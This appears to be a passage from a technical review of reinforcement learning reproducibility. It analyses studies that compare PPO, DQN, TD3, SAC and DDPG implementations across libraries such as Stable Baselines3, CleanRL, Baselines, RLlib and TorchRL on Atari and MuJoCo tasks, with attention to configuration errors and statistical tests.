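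Knopov and Shvai give a real example, though from image recognition rather than reinforcement learning. An earlier study by Knopov had trained a model with two methods, twice each. The average scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 did not show that the methods were equivalent (p = 0.33). With two runs per method, the test had only about a 3% chance of doing so. The formula gives 12 runs per method, but this number is very uncertain (95% interval 4 to 3,542) because it relies on the spread of just four runs. Knopov and Shvai therefore suggest a pilot study, a cautious estimate of the spread, and at least five runs per method whatever the formula gives.

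The right margin for comparing libraries depends on the claim. If a paper reports that a new method beats PPO by 5%, and its PPO came from a different library, the two versions of PPO must match to well within 5%. A margin of 20% might be enough for a claim that one algorithm scores twice as high as another.

The researchers also have to decide whether the margin applies to the average across tasks or to each task. If library A scores 20% higher than library B on half of the games and 20% lower on the other half, their average scores could be equivalent, and the average probability of improvement could be exactly 0.5, although the libraries differ on every game. To claim that two libraries are interchangeable on every game, the researchers need enough runs to pass the test on each one.

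## Five PPO libraries compared on 56 Atari games

Differential testing is a standard way for software engineers to compare two programs that should behave alike. They give both programs the same input and treat any difference in output as a sign that something is wrong. Hundal and colleagues adapted this method to reinforcement learning, where even a single program gives a different output each time. They gave each implementation the same hyperparameters and compared scores from several runs, using stratified bootstrap intervals to account for chance.

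### The pilot study of DQN

The team began with DQN because researchers had studied and standardised it for years. If DQN results differed between libraries, results for newer algorithms probably would too. The team trained five DQN implementations on three Atari games, with the same hyperparameters and five runs of each implementation on each game. One implementation was their own, and Dopamine's was the reference. Most of the others did worse than Dopamine's, with lower final scores or a wider spread between runs.

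To find out why, the team compared the code of Stable Baselines3 and Dopamine. DQN's input is a stack of the last four images, but only one image exists when an episode starts. Stable Baselines3 fills the missing slots with copies of that image, while Dopamine fills them with zeros. This difference affects only the first three inputs of an episode, so it probably matters little.

The libraries also differ in how they lower ε, the probability of a random action. Stable Baselines3 starts lowering it immediately, while Dopamine starts after a delay. If two programs both lower ε from 1 to 0.1 over 250,000 steps, but one starts 50,000 steps later, then at step 50,000 one agent acts randomly 82% of the time and the other 100%, so they collect different experience from the same settings.

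Hundal and colleagues suggest that the ε schedules could explain why the learning curves rose at different speeds, but they did not rerun the programs with matching schedules. They also don't say whether they matched the life-loss option, which Castro found to be on by default in Stable Baselines3 and off in Dopamine. The pilot shows that the scores differed on three games, but not why.

### The design of the PPO study

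For the main study, the team switched from DQN to PPO because it needs much less memory. On Atari, DQN stores about a million past states and PPO about a thousand, so the team's servers could train eight PPO agents at once but only two DQN agents. The five libraries they chose were Baselines, which contains the original PPO, and the four most popular libraries still actively maintained: RLlib, Stable Baselines3, Tianshou and CleanRL.

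All five libraries received the original implementation's hyperparameters. hexonfox (2024) listed the settings in full when reporting the results to CleanRL's developers in *Possible inconsistencies with the PPO implementation*. PPO ran eight copies of a game for 128 steps each, then trained on these 1,024 steps for four epochs in minibatches of 256, which makes 16 weight updates per batch. The clipping range was 0.1 for both the policy and the value estimate. The wrapper settings turned the life-loss option on, clipped rewards, used no sticky actions and limited episodes to 108,000 frames.

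The team trained five agents per library on each of 56 games, 1,400 agents in all. Each agent trained for ten million steps, or 40 million frames, a fifth of the traditional length. The study took about 10,000 GPU hours. The team converted each agent's average return over the last 100 training episodes into a human-normalised score, and called an agent superhuman if it scored above 1.

### Three high scorers and two low scorers

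In Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines, 50% of the runs were superhuman. In RLlib and Tianshou, fewer than 15% were.

The team also calculated the probability of improvement for each pair of libraries. They called one library better than another if the 95% confidence interval for this probability lay entirely above 0.5 and its upper end was above 0.75. By this standard, each of the three high scorers was better than RLlib and Tianshou, and none of the three was better than either of the others.

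The table gives the average game scores for seven of the 56 games.

| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Tianshou | RLlib |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.6 | 20.5 | 20.8 | −19.9 |
| Boxing | 93.6 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 89.6 | 1.9 |
| Enduro | 882 | 1,019 | 999 | 940 | 0 |
| Breakout | 418 | 411 | 407 | 20.4 | 1.9 |
| Alien | 1,395 | 1,609 | 1,752 | 33.4 | 290 |
| Battle Zone | 23,426 | 19,256 | 20,734 | 3.9 | 3,486 |
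| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 54.1 | 24,055 |

RLlib's agents barely learned, scoring −19.9 on Pong, where the worst possible score is −21. Tianshou's agents scored about as well as the best libraries on some games and almost nothing on others. No library made real progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where rewards are rare, so similar scores on those two games are weak evidence that the programs are alike.

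### Tianshou's low scores

Hundal and colleagues opened an issue with each library's developers. Tianshou's developers investigated and confirmed that a misleading code example in their repository had caused the discrepancies. The paper doesn't describe the mistake in the example, but its table of scores offers a clue.

The paper attributes Tianshou's good results on games such as Pong to the games' simplicity and low maximum scores. But Tianshou also did well on Enduro, where scores reach about 1,000. Pong, Boxing and Enduro all award points mostly one at a time. On Battle Zone, where every target is worth at least 1,000 points, Tianshou averaged 3.9, while even RLlib's agents averaged 3,486.

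These numbers make sense if the Tianshou runs recorded clipped rewards, which count every gain as 1, and restarted the total whenever the agent lost a life. On Breakout, the three leading libraries scored a little over 400 points, which requires clearing most of the first wall of 108 bricks. That is about 21 bricks for each of the five lives, close to Tianshou's recorded score of 20.4. If this inference is right, Tianshou's agents may have played about as well as those from the leading libraries, and the study recorded the wrong quantity. Tianshou's developers publish their own Atari results, with ten seeds and ten million steps per experiment, and comparing against those would be a good check.

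*PPO results do not match StableBaselines3 results with same settings*, a post on RLlib's forum, reports an average score of more than 1,000 on Alien with Stable Baselines3 and less than 100 with RLlib. The posted RLlib code clips rewards inside the environment, so RLlib logs the clipped score, while Stable Baselines3 records the score before clipping. Alien awards at least ten points at a time, so a game worth 1,000 points would appear in the RLlib log as 100 or less. The two agents may therefore have performed much more similarly than the averages suggest.

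### RLlib's low scores and configuration errors

Clipped rewards cannot explain RLlib's results, because Pong's rewards are already +1 and −1. RLlib's developers had not acknowledged the issue about PPO when the paper appeared. They responded to a separate issue about RLlib's SAC, which turned out to be caused by an inconsistency in the code. According to Hundal and colleagues, that inconsistency was in version 2.2.0 and remained in 2.34.0.

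The main alternative explanation is that the team configured RLlib incorrectly. Hundal and colleagues respond that they followed each library's code examples closely, rechecked the code and contacted the developers about discrepancies they could not resolve. They add that a configuration error could affect only the unexplained gap for RLlib's PPO, which is a small part of their results, and would not change their main conclusions.

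RLlib's PPO can learn Breakout and BeamRider much better than it did in this study. The ICLR Blog Track post lists published RLlib scores of 201 on Breakout and 4,480 on BeamRider, compared with 1.9 and 467 here. The published runs may have used different settings.

*Unable to replicate original PPO performance*, another post on RLlib's forum, lists the same settings as hexonfox. It reports about 300 on Alien and −20 on Pong, almost exactly the study's RLlib scores, so its code is probably the study's code or close to it. Two lines look suspect:

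- **The value-clipping setting.** The code sets `vf_clip_param` to 0.1 to match the other libraries. In OpenAI's PPO, this number limits how far the value estimate can move. In RLlib, it caps the squared error itself, and its default is 10. With a cap of 0.1, an estimate more than about 0.32 from its target produces no gradient, so the value network can't correct its larger errors.
- **The image format.** RLlib's Atari wrapper supplies the stacked images as an 84 × 84 × 4 block, but the network in the post expects 4 × 84 × 84. The code converts between them with a reshape, which keeps the numbers in their stored order and only changes how they are grouped. Each of the network's four input images then contains a scrambled mixture of all four frames from one quarter of the screen.

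The image problem would be an error in the user's code. The clipping problem is partly the library's fault, because researchers can reasonably expect a value to mean the same thing when they copy it from one program to another. Neither has been confirmed as the cause, but rerunning RLlib with both lines corrected would test them.

Other users have struggled with RLlib's PPO. In *Issues reproducing stable-baselines3 PPO performance with rllib*, mjlbach tried to match every hyperparameter and the network design on a different task but could not reach Stable Baselines3's performance. *Pong PPO from tuned example v2.4.0 not converging* reports a score no higher than −19 after 50 million steps, using RLlib's own example settings for Pong with one changed to avoid an error. These results could come from a fault in RLlib or from the difficulty of configuring it.

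The gap between 50% and 15% therefore suggests that a careful team can follow a library's examples and still get results far below what the library can achieve. It is weak evidence about the PPO code in these libraries. Such poor results are a serious problem for anyone who uses a library for a baseline, but they call for a different remedy from a fault in the learning code.

### Nine games that separate the leading libraries

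The comparison among the three high scorers is more informative, because those libraries are less likely to have configuration errors. For each game, Hundal and colleagues ran a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than the spread within the groups would explain. The differences were significant on nine of the 56 games. The column "Baselines, capped" shows Baselines' score after the team corrected a fault in its episode length, and the last two columns give the p-values before and after that correction.

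| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines, capped | p before | p after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.092 |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 | 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.11 |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 | 0.0047 | 0.0057 |
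| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | 9,654 | 0.00029 | 0.036 |
| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 | 0.0092 | 0.996 |
| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 | 0.014 | 0.0082 |

The fault came from the package that supplies the games. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL use Gymnasium, which ends an episode after 108,000 frames, or roughly 30 minutes of play. Baselines uses the older Gym, which allowed longer episodes. The team had listed the 108,000-frame limit among its matched settings, but Baselines did not apply it.

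rajdeepsh, in *Atari environments do not default to 108K frames (27K steps) per episode*, reported the fault to Baselines and posted a one-line fix. Adding the limit removed the significant differences on Atlantis, Double Dunk and Tennis. On Atlantis, Baselines' score fell by more than half, probably because a good agent keeps earning points for as long as the game lasts. On Double Dunk and Tennis, the limit raised the score by about ten points. Hundal and colleagues explain that without the limit an agent spends longer in one game before it restarts, which changes the experience it trains on.

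The team found two more differences in the code and tested each by removing it and rerunning the programs. Baselines clips gradients with a TensorFlow function that works differently from the PyTorch function in the other two libraries, but the same discrepancies remained when the team switched off gradient clipping in all three. Baselines can also average gradients over several processes, which the other two do not do. Switching this off made no difference either, which is unsurprising if the team ran Baselines with the command that rajdeepsh posted, because that command starts a single process and so there is nothing to average.

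### The six remaining games

After the fix, six games still showed significant differences. When Hundal and colleagues reported these, the developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL identified two more inconsistencies, in the handling of time limits and in value clipping. Hundal and colleagues say these could account for the remaining differences, but they did not test whether they do.

On Gopher, Krull, Robotank and Zaxxon, Stable Baselines3 differs from the other two libraries. This fits both proposals, because its PPO handles time limits differently and lacks the maximum in OpenAI's value-clipping formula. The formula matters here because the study gave every library the same clipping range of 0.1, which turned on value clipping in Stable Baselines3, where it is off by default. Matching the settings may therefore have created a discrepancy that the default settings would not show.

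Time limits are the less likely of the two causes. They matter only when an agent survives for 30 minutes, which is rare on most Atari games. A CleanRL contributor who raised time limits in a reply to hexonfox was also unsure how much they would matter on Atari.

Neither inconsistency can explain the results on Chopper Command, where Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL score about the same as each other and about six times as high as Baselines. CleanRL handles time limits and value clipping the way Baselines does, so the cause must be something that Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL share and Baselines lacks. Two candidates are the newer game package and the PyTorch toolkit.

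### Which of the nine differences could be chance

A commenter on hexonfox's report asked whether random seeds could explain the differences. hexonfox thought not, because the other 50 games also used random seeds and gave consistent results. But chance would produce this pattern of a few false positives among many games that agree. Even if the three libraries were identical, 56 tests at the 5% level would produce 2.8 significant results on average.

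Nine significant results are too many to attribute to chance alone. If the tests are independent, chance would produce nine or more about 0.2% of the time. It would produce six or more about 6% of the time, so the six that remain after the fix are not strong evidence by themselves.

The Bonferroni correction guards against false alarms by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. For 56 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0009. Applied to the published p-values, it leaves four significant games before the fix: Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull. After the fix, only Chopper Command remains. (These are calculations from the paper's tables. Hundal and colleagues did not correct for multiple tests, although they warn that an ANOVA does not identify which library is the outlier and that an insignificant result does not show that there is no effect.)

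The Krull results show how unstable a p-value from five runs can be. The fix barely changed Baselines' average, from 9,536 to 9,654, but the p-value rose more than a hundredfold. The published test results imply that the variance within the groups more than tripled. The new Baselines runs happened to be more spread out than the old ones, so the same gap was less convincing.

The Bonferroni correction is strict, so the libraries may still differ on some games where the difference was not significant under it. Gopher is the most likely case, since Stable Baselines3 scored less than a third as much as the other two both before and after the fix. Running more seeds on Gopher would test this with little compute.

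The libraries may still differ on the 47 games without a significant difference. On Kangaroo, Stable Baselines3 averaged 8,087, compared with 4,623 for CleanRL and 4,368 for Baselines (p = 0.37). On Yars' Revenge, CleanRL averaged 43,312, compared with 22,769 and 26,453 for the others (p = 0.40). Gaps of this size could come from the code or from one or two lucky runs, and five runs per library are too few to tell which.

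### Small sets of games

Hundal and colleagues recommend testing on many games. They point out that with any of the small subsets proposed with Atari-5, they would have missed the discrepancies on six of the nine games.

This is a good argument for a broad search for faults. A fault such as the missing frame limit affects only games that last long enough, and no one can know in advance which games a hidden fault will affect. But Atari-5 was designed to predict results on the full collection, where the three leading libraries were level, so a subset that showed no overall difference between them would have been correct.

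With a fixed budget, testing more games also means fewer runs on each. The team trained 280 agents per library. On only five games, they could have trained 56 agents on each, enough to detect much smaller differences, but only on those games. One option is to screen many games with a few runs each, then do many more runs on the games where the libraries seem to differ, using new seeds so that lucky runs from the screening don't count twice.

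### How the leading libraries came to agree

As the ICLR Blog Track team point out, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL follow the details of OpenAI's final code, so the three high scorers are not independent attempts to implement PPO from the paper. CleanRL's documentation describes a check of its Atari program against Baselines on Pong, BeamRider and Breakout, with three seeds each. The agreement among the three libraries shows that careful copying reproduces the scores, but not that programmers who start from the published algorithm would get equal scores.

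Hundal and colleagues' check on three games was also limited. They found no significant difference between the leading libraries on any of those games, yet Baselines and CleanRL differ by a factor of more than six on Chopper Command.

The high-scoring libraries' results also match earlier ones, which makes a configuration error in those libraries' runs unlikely. On Breakout, all three averages are within about 5% of the scores in the ICLR Blog Track table. On BeamRider, the study found 3,255 for Stable Baselines3, 2,351 for CleanRL and 2,632 for Baselines, compared with 3,397, about 2,131 and 2,628 in the table.

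### Learning curves in Open RL Benchmark

Checking such comparisons usually requires the raw data, which few papers release. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of nearly 25,000 training runs, totaling 72,000 hours. Each run comes with its full settings, software versions and random seed, and the exact command that started it. The collection covers 12 libraries, including Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL.

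The paper opens with learning curves for several implementations of PPO and DQN on Atari games. The curves are there to show what the tool can plot, and the paper reports no test of whether the implementations differ, so they neither confirm nor contradict the results of Hundal and colleagues. The underlying data could be used to check those results, because anyone can download the runs, choose a statistic and repeat a suspicious run with the original software versions. The comparison would still need care, since the libraries evaluate their agents differently and sometimes use different names for the same measurement.

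One case study in the paper tests a PPO detail that programmers usually overlook. PPO's value network normally learns from a TD(λ) target, which blends the rewards received with the network's own estimates, while a Monte Carlo target uses only the rewards. The team retrieved the code and commands behind existing Stable Baselines3 runs, changed only this target and trained three agents on each of 15 tasks. The Monte Carlo version did worse on the Atari games but about equally well on MuJoCo's simulated robots and Box2D's simple two-dimensional physics tasks. Two PPO programs that differ in this detail could therefore look interchangeable on MuJoCo but not on Atari.

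The collection cannot settle the question of the two low scorers, because it contains no runs from RLlib or Tianshou.

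## Library comparisons on simulated robot control

The Atari study covered only PPO, so it could not show whether algorithms rank in the same order across libraries. Two studies on MuJoCo tasks covered more than one algorithm in each codebase.

### Codebases from 2015 to 2017

Henderson and colleagues ran the first comparison in the same 2017 paper as their experiment with random seeds. They took TRPO from its inventors' original code, OpenAI's Baselines, and rllab, a research toolkit from 2016. They took DDPG from Baselines, rllab and rllabplusplus, an extension of rllab. They tried to give each program the same hyperparameters and trained five agents per task for two million steps. The table gives the average final returns for networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

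| Algorithm | Codebase | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO | Original code | 2,674 | 1,939 |
| TRPO | Baselines | 2,828 | 205 |
| TRPO | rllab | 1,303 | 834 |
| DDPG | Baselines | 1,632 | 4,198 |
| DDPG | rllabplusplus | 593 | 2,771 |
| DDPG | rllab | 749 | 1,573 |

The original TRPO code scored more than nine times as high as the Baselines version on HalfCheetah, but slightly lower on Hopper. The choice of implementation alone could therefore have made TRPO look strong or weak on HalfCheetah.

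The settings did not match completely. The version of rllab that supplied TRPO offered only a linear value function, while the other two programs used a neural network. In the plotted TRPO comparison, rllab and the original code also used batches of 20,000 steps, four times the default. DDPG from rllabplusplus scored 593 on Hopper in one of the paper's two score tables and 343 in the other, for what looks like the same configuration. Some of the gaps may therefore come from settings or chance.

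The same numbers contain some support for the weaker form of the interchangeability assumption. In both Baselines and rllab, DDPG beat TRPO on HalfCheetah and TRPO beat DDPG on Hopper. The scores differed by a factor of two or more in most cases, but a reader would have drawn the same conclusion about which algorithm suits which task. (rllab's gap on HalfCheetah is within the uncertainty, so this is only suggestive.)

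### 1,440 runs in three current libraries

All of that code predates the libraries that researchers now use. In August 2025, Janssens published a comparison of the code of Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL, along with a larger experiment. He ran each library's PPO, TD3 and SAC on eight tasks: HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper, Walker2d, Swimmer, Reacher and two in which a cart balances one pole or two linked poles. He ran each program with four sets of hyperparameters, which were the defaults of the three libraries and the settings he took from the original paper. With five seeds for each combination, there were 1,440 runs of three million steps each. He tested the agents without random exploration, on 30 episodes at a time.

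Janssens matched a hyperparameter only if users could change it in all three libraries. Otherwise, each library kept its own value. Stable Baselines3's TD3 therefore still had a larger network and no exploration noise, and TorchRL's TD3 and SAC still collected 1,000 steps before each round of updates. For TD3 and SAC, the shared hyperparameter sets differed only in warm-up length.

He also removed CleanRL's built-in normalisation of observations and rewards, so that every agent received the same signals. This made the comparison of the learning code fairer, but CleanRL's PPO no longer behaved like the version people download. In a side test on three tasks, adding the normalisation to both CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 had a larger effect on the harder tasks and changed which library's PPO did better on Ant.

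### Agreement with the original papers

With the original papers' settings, 38.9% of the comparisons matched the published scores, 31.5% were worse and 29.6% were better. These percentages fit 21, 17 and 16 out of 54 comparisons. SAC scored below the published results most often. Janssens concludes that the libraries can largely match the original results, which is generous when fewer than four in ten comparisons did. But the libraries scored better about as often as they scored worse, so they were not generally weaker than the original programs.

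The test was also stricter than it looks, because Janssens checked whether the published average lay inside the 95% confidence interval for the new runs but ignored the uncertainty in the published average. His intervals are too narrow as well. On the single-pole task, where the maximum score is 1,000, one entry is 800.6 ± 349.6, exactly what a formula meant for large samples gives for four perfect runs and one run of 3 points. The usual formula for five runs gives ± 553, which is 58% wider. If the published scores were also averages of five equally variable runs, even identical programs would fail this test about 28% of the time. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the 61% that failed, though probably not all of it.

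The tasks had changed too. The PPO and TD3 papers used version 1 of the MuJoCo tasks and the SAC paper used version 2, while Janssens used version 4. He had tried to run the older versions, but had trouble with the old simulator files on the university's computing cluster. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* gives a history of the versions by the organisation that maintains them:

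- Version 1 corrected several configuration errors in the original tasks of 2016.
- Version 2 moved to a newer interface to the simulator in 2018.
- Version 3 let users change parts of a task, including its reward function.

Janssens suggests that altered rewards could explain some of the mismatches. The history only partly supports this, because making a reward adjustable does not by itself change its default. Adjustable rewards do mean that two papers can report scores on the same version 3 task with different rewards. The version change is also a poor explanation for SAC's results, since SAC had the smallest jump between versions but the most shortfalls.

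This has little effect on the comparisons between libraries, because all three ran on version 4. A small difference may remain, since Janssens installed each library with its own Python version and packages. According to the Farama Foundation, the simulator's behaviour shifts slightly between releases because the order of its arithmetic changes.

Someone who repeats an older study using the same task name may get a different version of the task. Gymnasium no longer includes version 1. EnvPool, a package that runs many environments at once, still accepts the names of versions 2 and 3, but EnvPool's *Mujoco (gym)* describes them as aliases in an implementation that follows versions 4 and 5.

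### The clearest gaps between libraries

The table shows three cases where the libraries' results differed greatly under one shared set of hyperparameters, each followed by the same case under another set.

| Algorithm and task | Shared settings | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | TorchRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, two linked poles | PPO paper | 1,643 | 9,358 | 4,045 |
| PPO, two linked poles | CleanRL defaults | 9,354 | 9,349 | 8,694 |
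| TD3, HalfCheetah | Stable Baselines3 defaults | 4,804 | 9,852 | 9,037 |
| TD3, HalfCheetah | CleanRL defaults | 12,030 | 13,213 | 14,168 |
| SAC, HalfCheetah | Stable Baselines3 defaults | 4,366 | 10,857 | 12,691 |
| SAC, HalfCheetah | TorchRL defaults | 15,047 | 15,868 | 11,216 |

Janssens's explanations for these gaps are conjectures. For PPO on the two linked poles, he points to time limits, which CleanRL treats as real endings and the other two libraries do not. Time limits can be at most part of the cause, because Stable Baselines3 handled them the same way in both rows and its score still rose from 1,643 to 9,354.

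For TD3, he lists Stable Baselines3's larger network, its missing exploration noise, its training on rescaled actions, and a flaw in handling time limits that the library does not actually have. The missing noise is the most plausible explanation. Stable Baselines3's default warm-up is 100 steps, and once it ends, a TD3 agent without noise takes no random actions. With the other libraries' 25,000-step warm-up, the agent starts with far more varied experience, and most of the gap disappears.

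The SAC results are harder to explain. With a warm-up of 100 steps, TorchRL scored almost three times as high as Stable Baselines3, but with a warm-up of 25,000 steps, Stable Baselines3 scored a third higher than TorchRL. Janssens suspects a combination of causes, including different learning rates, different limits on how randomly the agent may act, and TorchRL's updates in blocks of 1,000. A study that tested only one of these warm-up lengths would have ranked the libraries in the wrong order for the other.

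Some pairs of programs agreed well. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL had published very different scores for PPO on HalfCheetah, but they had used different versions of the task. When Janssens ran both on version 4 with Stable Baselines3's settings and without normalisation, they averaged 2,242 and 2,243. Their scores were also within each other's uncertainty under the other three sets of settings. So the published gap probably came from the set-up and had little to do with the learning code.

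### Five seeds and some accidental repeats

The thesis lists the same TD3 values from CleanRL, TorchRL and the TD3 paper for every setting Janssens could change. He therefore ran each library's TD3 in three batches of five seeds, all with the same settings, and the results show how much a five-run average can vary. TorchRL's TD3 averaged 3,668, 2,310 and 3,649 on Hopper. A paper that reported only the second result would have given a score more than a third lower than the other two.

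The repeats also showed a consistent difference on HalfCheetah. Stable Baselines3's TD3 scored between 11,984 and 12,057 in the three batches, while CleanRL's and TorchRL's never fell below 13,213. Over all 15 runs per library, Stable Baselines3 was about 10% behind CleanRL and 13% behind TorchRL. These gaps are much smaller than those in the table above, but they are better evidence that the libraries' scores differ, because they appeared in all three batches.

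A similar check on PPO is less reassuring. The thesis lists the same values for Stable Baselines3's defaults and for the PPO paper's settings, yet Stable Baselines3's PPO averaged 4,035 on Walker2d with the defaults and 1,737 with the paper's settings. On the two linked poles, the averages were 7,537 and 1,643. Chance is very unlikely to produce gaps of this size, so the runs probably differed in a setting that the thesis doesn't list. Until someone finds it, the PPO results under the paper's settings, including the largest gap in the table, deserve less trust than the rest.

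### Whether the ranking of algorithms survives

Janssens also asked whether PPO, TD3 and SAC rank in the same order in every library. He found that they mostly do when the libraries share hyperparameters, with the main exceptions on Swimmer and Walker2d. When each library used its own defaults, he judged that the ranking arguably changed in half of the cases.

This is the strongest evidence for the weaker form of the assumption, but it rests on comparing plots by eye. The scores in the thesis allow a rough check on seven of the tasks, leaving out the single-pole task because most agents reach the maximum score. These seven tasks give 28 combinations of task and shared settings. The same algorithm had the highest average score in all three libraries in only about half of the combinations, and the full order of the three algorithms was the same in five, so by this standard "mostly preserved"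 overstates the agreement.

However, many of those changes in order are between averages that cannot be distinguished with only five runs. A stricter check is to look for contradictions, where algorithm A beats algorithm B in one library and loses to it in another, and the confidence intervals do not overlap in either. Under shared settings, there are no contradictions on any task. The closest case is SAC against TD3 on HalfCheetah with TorchRL's settings. SAC leads by about 3,000 points in Stable Baselines3 and trails by about 2,600 in TorchRL, where the two intervals barely overlap. The absence of contradictions is notable because Janssens's intervals are too narrow, which makes contradictions easier to find. But the small number of runs could still explain it, since high uncertainty can also hide real reversals.

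The large gap between PPO and the other two algorithms, TD3 and SAC, clearly persists on some tasks. On HalfCheetah, PPO came last in every library under all four sets of hyperparameters. On Ant and Walker2d, it came last in every library under every set except Stable Baselines3's defaults. The order of TD3 and SAC was much less stable.

The comparison with separate defaults regroups the same runs and shows a sharp difference between libraries. With each library's defaults, TD3 was the worst of the three algorithms on seven of the eight tasks in Stable Baselines3 but on only one in CleanRL. A newcomer could therefore reasonably conclude that TD3 is a poor choice after trying all three in Stable Baselines3, but not after trying them in CleanRL. The warm-up probably explains much of this difference, because TD3 did much better on most tasks in Stable Baselines3 when it had the longer one. The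 only clear contradiction also appears here, on Swimmer, where SAC beats TD3 in Stable Baselines3 and TD3 beats SAC in CleanRL.

Some of the rankings on Swimmer may reflect which programs produced agents that scored well without swimming properly. Henderson and colleagues watched videos of agents on an earlier version of the task and found that an agent could earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing. Most of the higher TD3 scores on Swimmer in the 2025 runs are between 120 and 136.

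The three forms of the assumption do not hold equally well in these experiments. Equal scores are the easiest to rule out, because TD3's scores on HalfCheetah differed between libraries by 10% or more in repeated batches. Rankings are reliable when the gap between algorithms is large and the hyperparameters are shared, but not when the algorithms are close or the libraries are run with their default settings. Whether a paper's conclusion holds across libraries therefore depends on what it claims. TD3 and SAC would have beaten PPO on HalfCheetah in any of the three libraries, but whether SAC beat TD3 would have depended on the library and on the length of a warm-up that many papers do not mention.

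### Comparisons on other tasks

Few studies compare libraries directly. Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and Khomh compared Stable Baselines, Keras-rl and Tensorforce on software-testing tasks in *A Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Software Testing Tasks* (2022). According to Janssens, they found differences in performance and attributed them to how many hyperparameters each library lets users tune. Differences in the learning code would be a separate explanation. The libraries also offer different algorithms, with Keras-rl providing the fewest, so choosing a library partly means choosing an algorithm.

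Janssens mentions two other comparisons, with conflicting results. In a 2025 paper, Benad, Röder and Eppe show that algorithms from CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 perform comparably. But A2C performed differently on some environments after the developers of Stable Baselines moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch to create Stable Baselines3.

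## Repeating a published study with a different implementation

Janssens's runs show that the ranking of two algorithms can depend on the library. Researchers can test whether a published finding also depends on the library by repeating the study with another implementation. Hundal and colleagues did this for one of the 23 papers in their review, a 2017 workshop paper that gives advice on setting up DDPG and TRPO.

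### The original advice on DDPG

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, investigated why results for two baselines, TRPO and DDPG, were hard to reproduce. They used the rllab implementation of TRPO and the DDPG implementation released with Q-Prop, a later algorithm, because other papers had used them for comparison. They changed one hyperparameter at a time on HalfCheetah and Hopper, with five runs for each value.

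On HalfCheetah, they reported three results for DDPG:

- A network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 units beat one with two layers of 64 and one with layers of 100, 50 and 25.
- Leaving the rewards unscaled gave much higher returns than multiplying them by a constant, although two earlier papers had reported 0.1 as the best multiplier.
- Minibatches of 128 did better than minibatches of 32 or 64, which performed alike.

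Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change the size of the critic's learning targets, and implementations can respond to that differently. On Hopper, DDPG was unstable with every network, and most of the settings mattered less.

Islam and colleagues recommended that researchers report every hyperparameter, tune their baselines reasonably well, give averages and standard deviations instead of maximum returns, and average more than five runs. They also asked for well-tuned public implementations with preset hyperparameters.

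Islam and colleagues' results show that a repetition can miss a published score even when it builds on the same code. The Q-Prop paper had reported a maximum average return of 7,490 for DDPG on HalfCheetah. Islam and colleagues reached 4,461 with more training episodes. Different settings may explain the gap.

### The repetition with Stable Baselines3

Hundal and colleagues chose this study because it was simple, had more than 300 citations and described its settings in detail. They repeated the three DDPG experiments on HalfCheetah with Stable Baselines3's DDPG, using the original hyperparameters and five runs for each value. They judged the results by the probability of improvement, using the same criterion as in their PPO comparison.

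| Hyperparameter | Islam and colleagues | Hundal and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | (400, 300) beat both alternatives | (400, 300) tied with (100, 100), and both beat (100, 50, 25) |
| Reward scale | 1 beat both alternatives | no scale beat another |
| Minibatch size | 128 beat 32 and 64 | 128 beat 32 and 64 |

Hundal and colleagues conclude that a change of implementation was enough to "flip" two of the three outcomes, but no winning value became a losing one. In the original study, each of the three winning values beat two alternatives, for a total of six wins. In the repetition, three of those wins held up and three became ties. A Stable Baselines3 user who followed the 2017 advice would have chosen settings that no tested alternative beat, but would have used a larger network than necessary and would not have seen the expected gain.

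The ties are also weak evidence that the advantages had disappeared. Colas and colleagues showed that five runs each can easily miss a large gap between two versions of DDPG on this task. Hundal and colleagues justify their five runs by citing the Atari benchmark, but the bootstrap there pools results from dozens of games, while here it has only one task. The two studies also used different standards for a win. Islam and colleagues reported significance tests for TRPO's settings but judged DDPG's from learning curves.

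The two studies may also have compared different networks. The text of the 2017 paper lists (64, 64) as the third network, while the repetition used (100, 100). If the original study never tested a (100, 100) network, the repetition's tie with that network doesn't contradict the original result. The only pair of networks in both texts is (400, 300) and (100, 50, 25), and the original result held for that pair.

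Hundal and colleagues compared their runs with the published results instead of rerunning the 2017 program. That program used version 1 of HalfCheetah, which Gymnasium no longer includes, and Hundal and colleagues do not say which version they used. So the code, the random seeds and probably the environment all changed. The repetition shows that some of the 2017 advice did not carry over to a newer set-up, but it does not show whether the DDPG code was the reason.

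### A design that isolates the implementation

To isolate the effect of the code, researchers would have to run both DDPG programs on the same version of HalfCheetah, with the same settings, the same way of measuring returns and enough runs. Testing a large and a small network in each program would take four groups of runs. They could also run the old program on the old version of the environment to check whether the 2017 result was reproducible.

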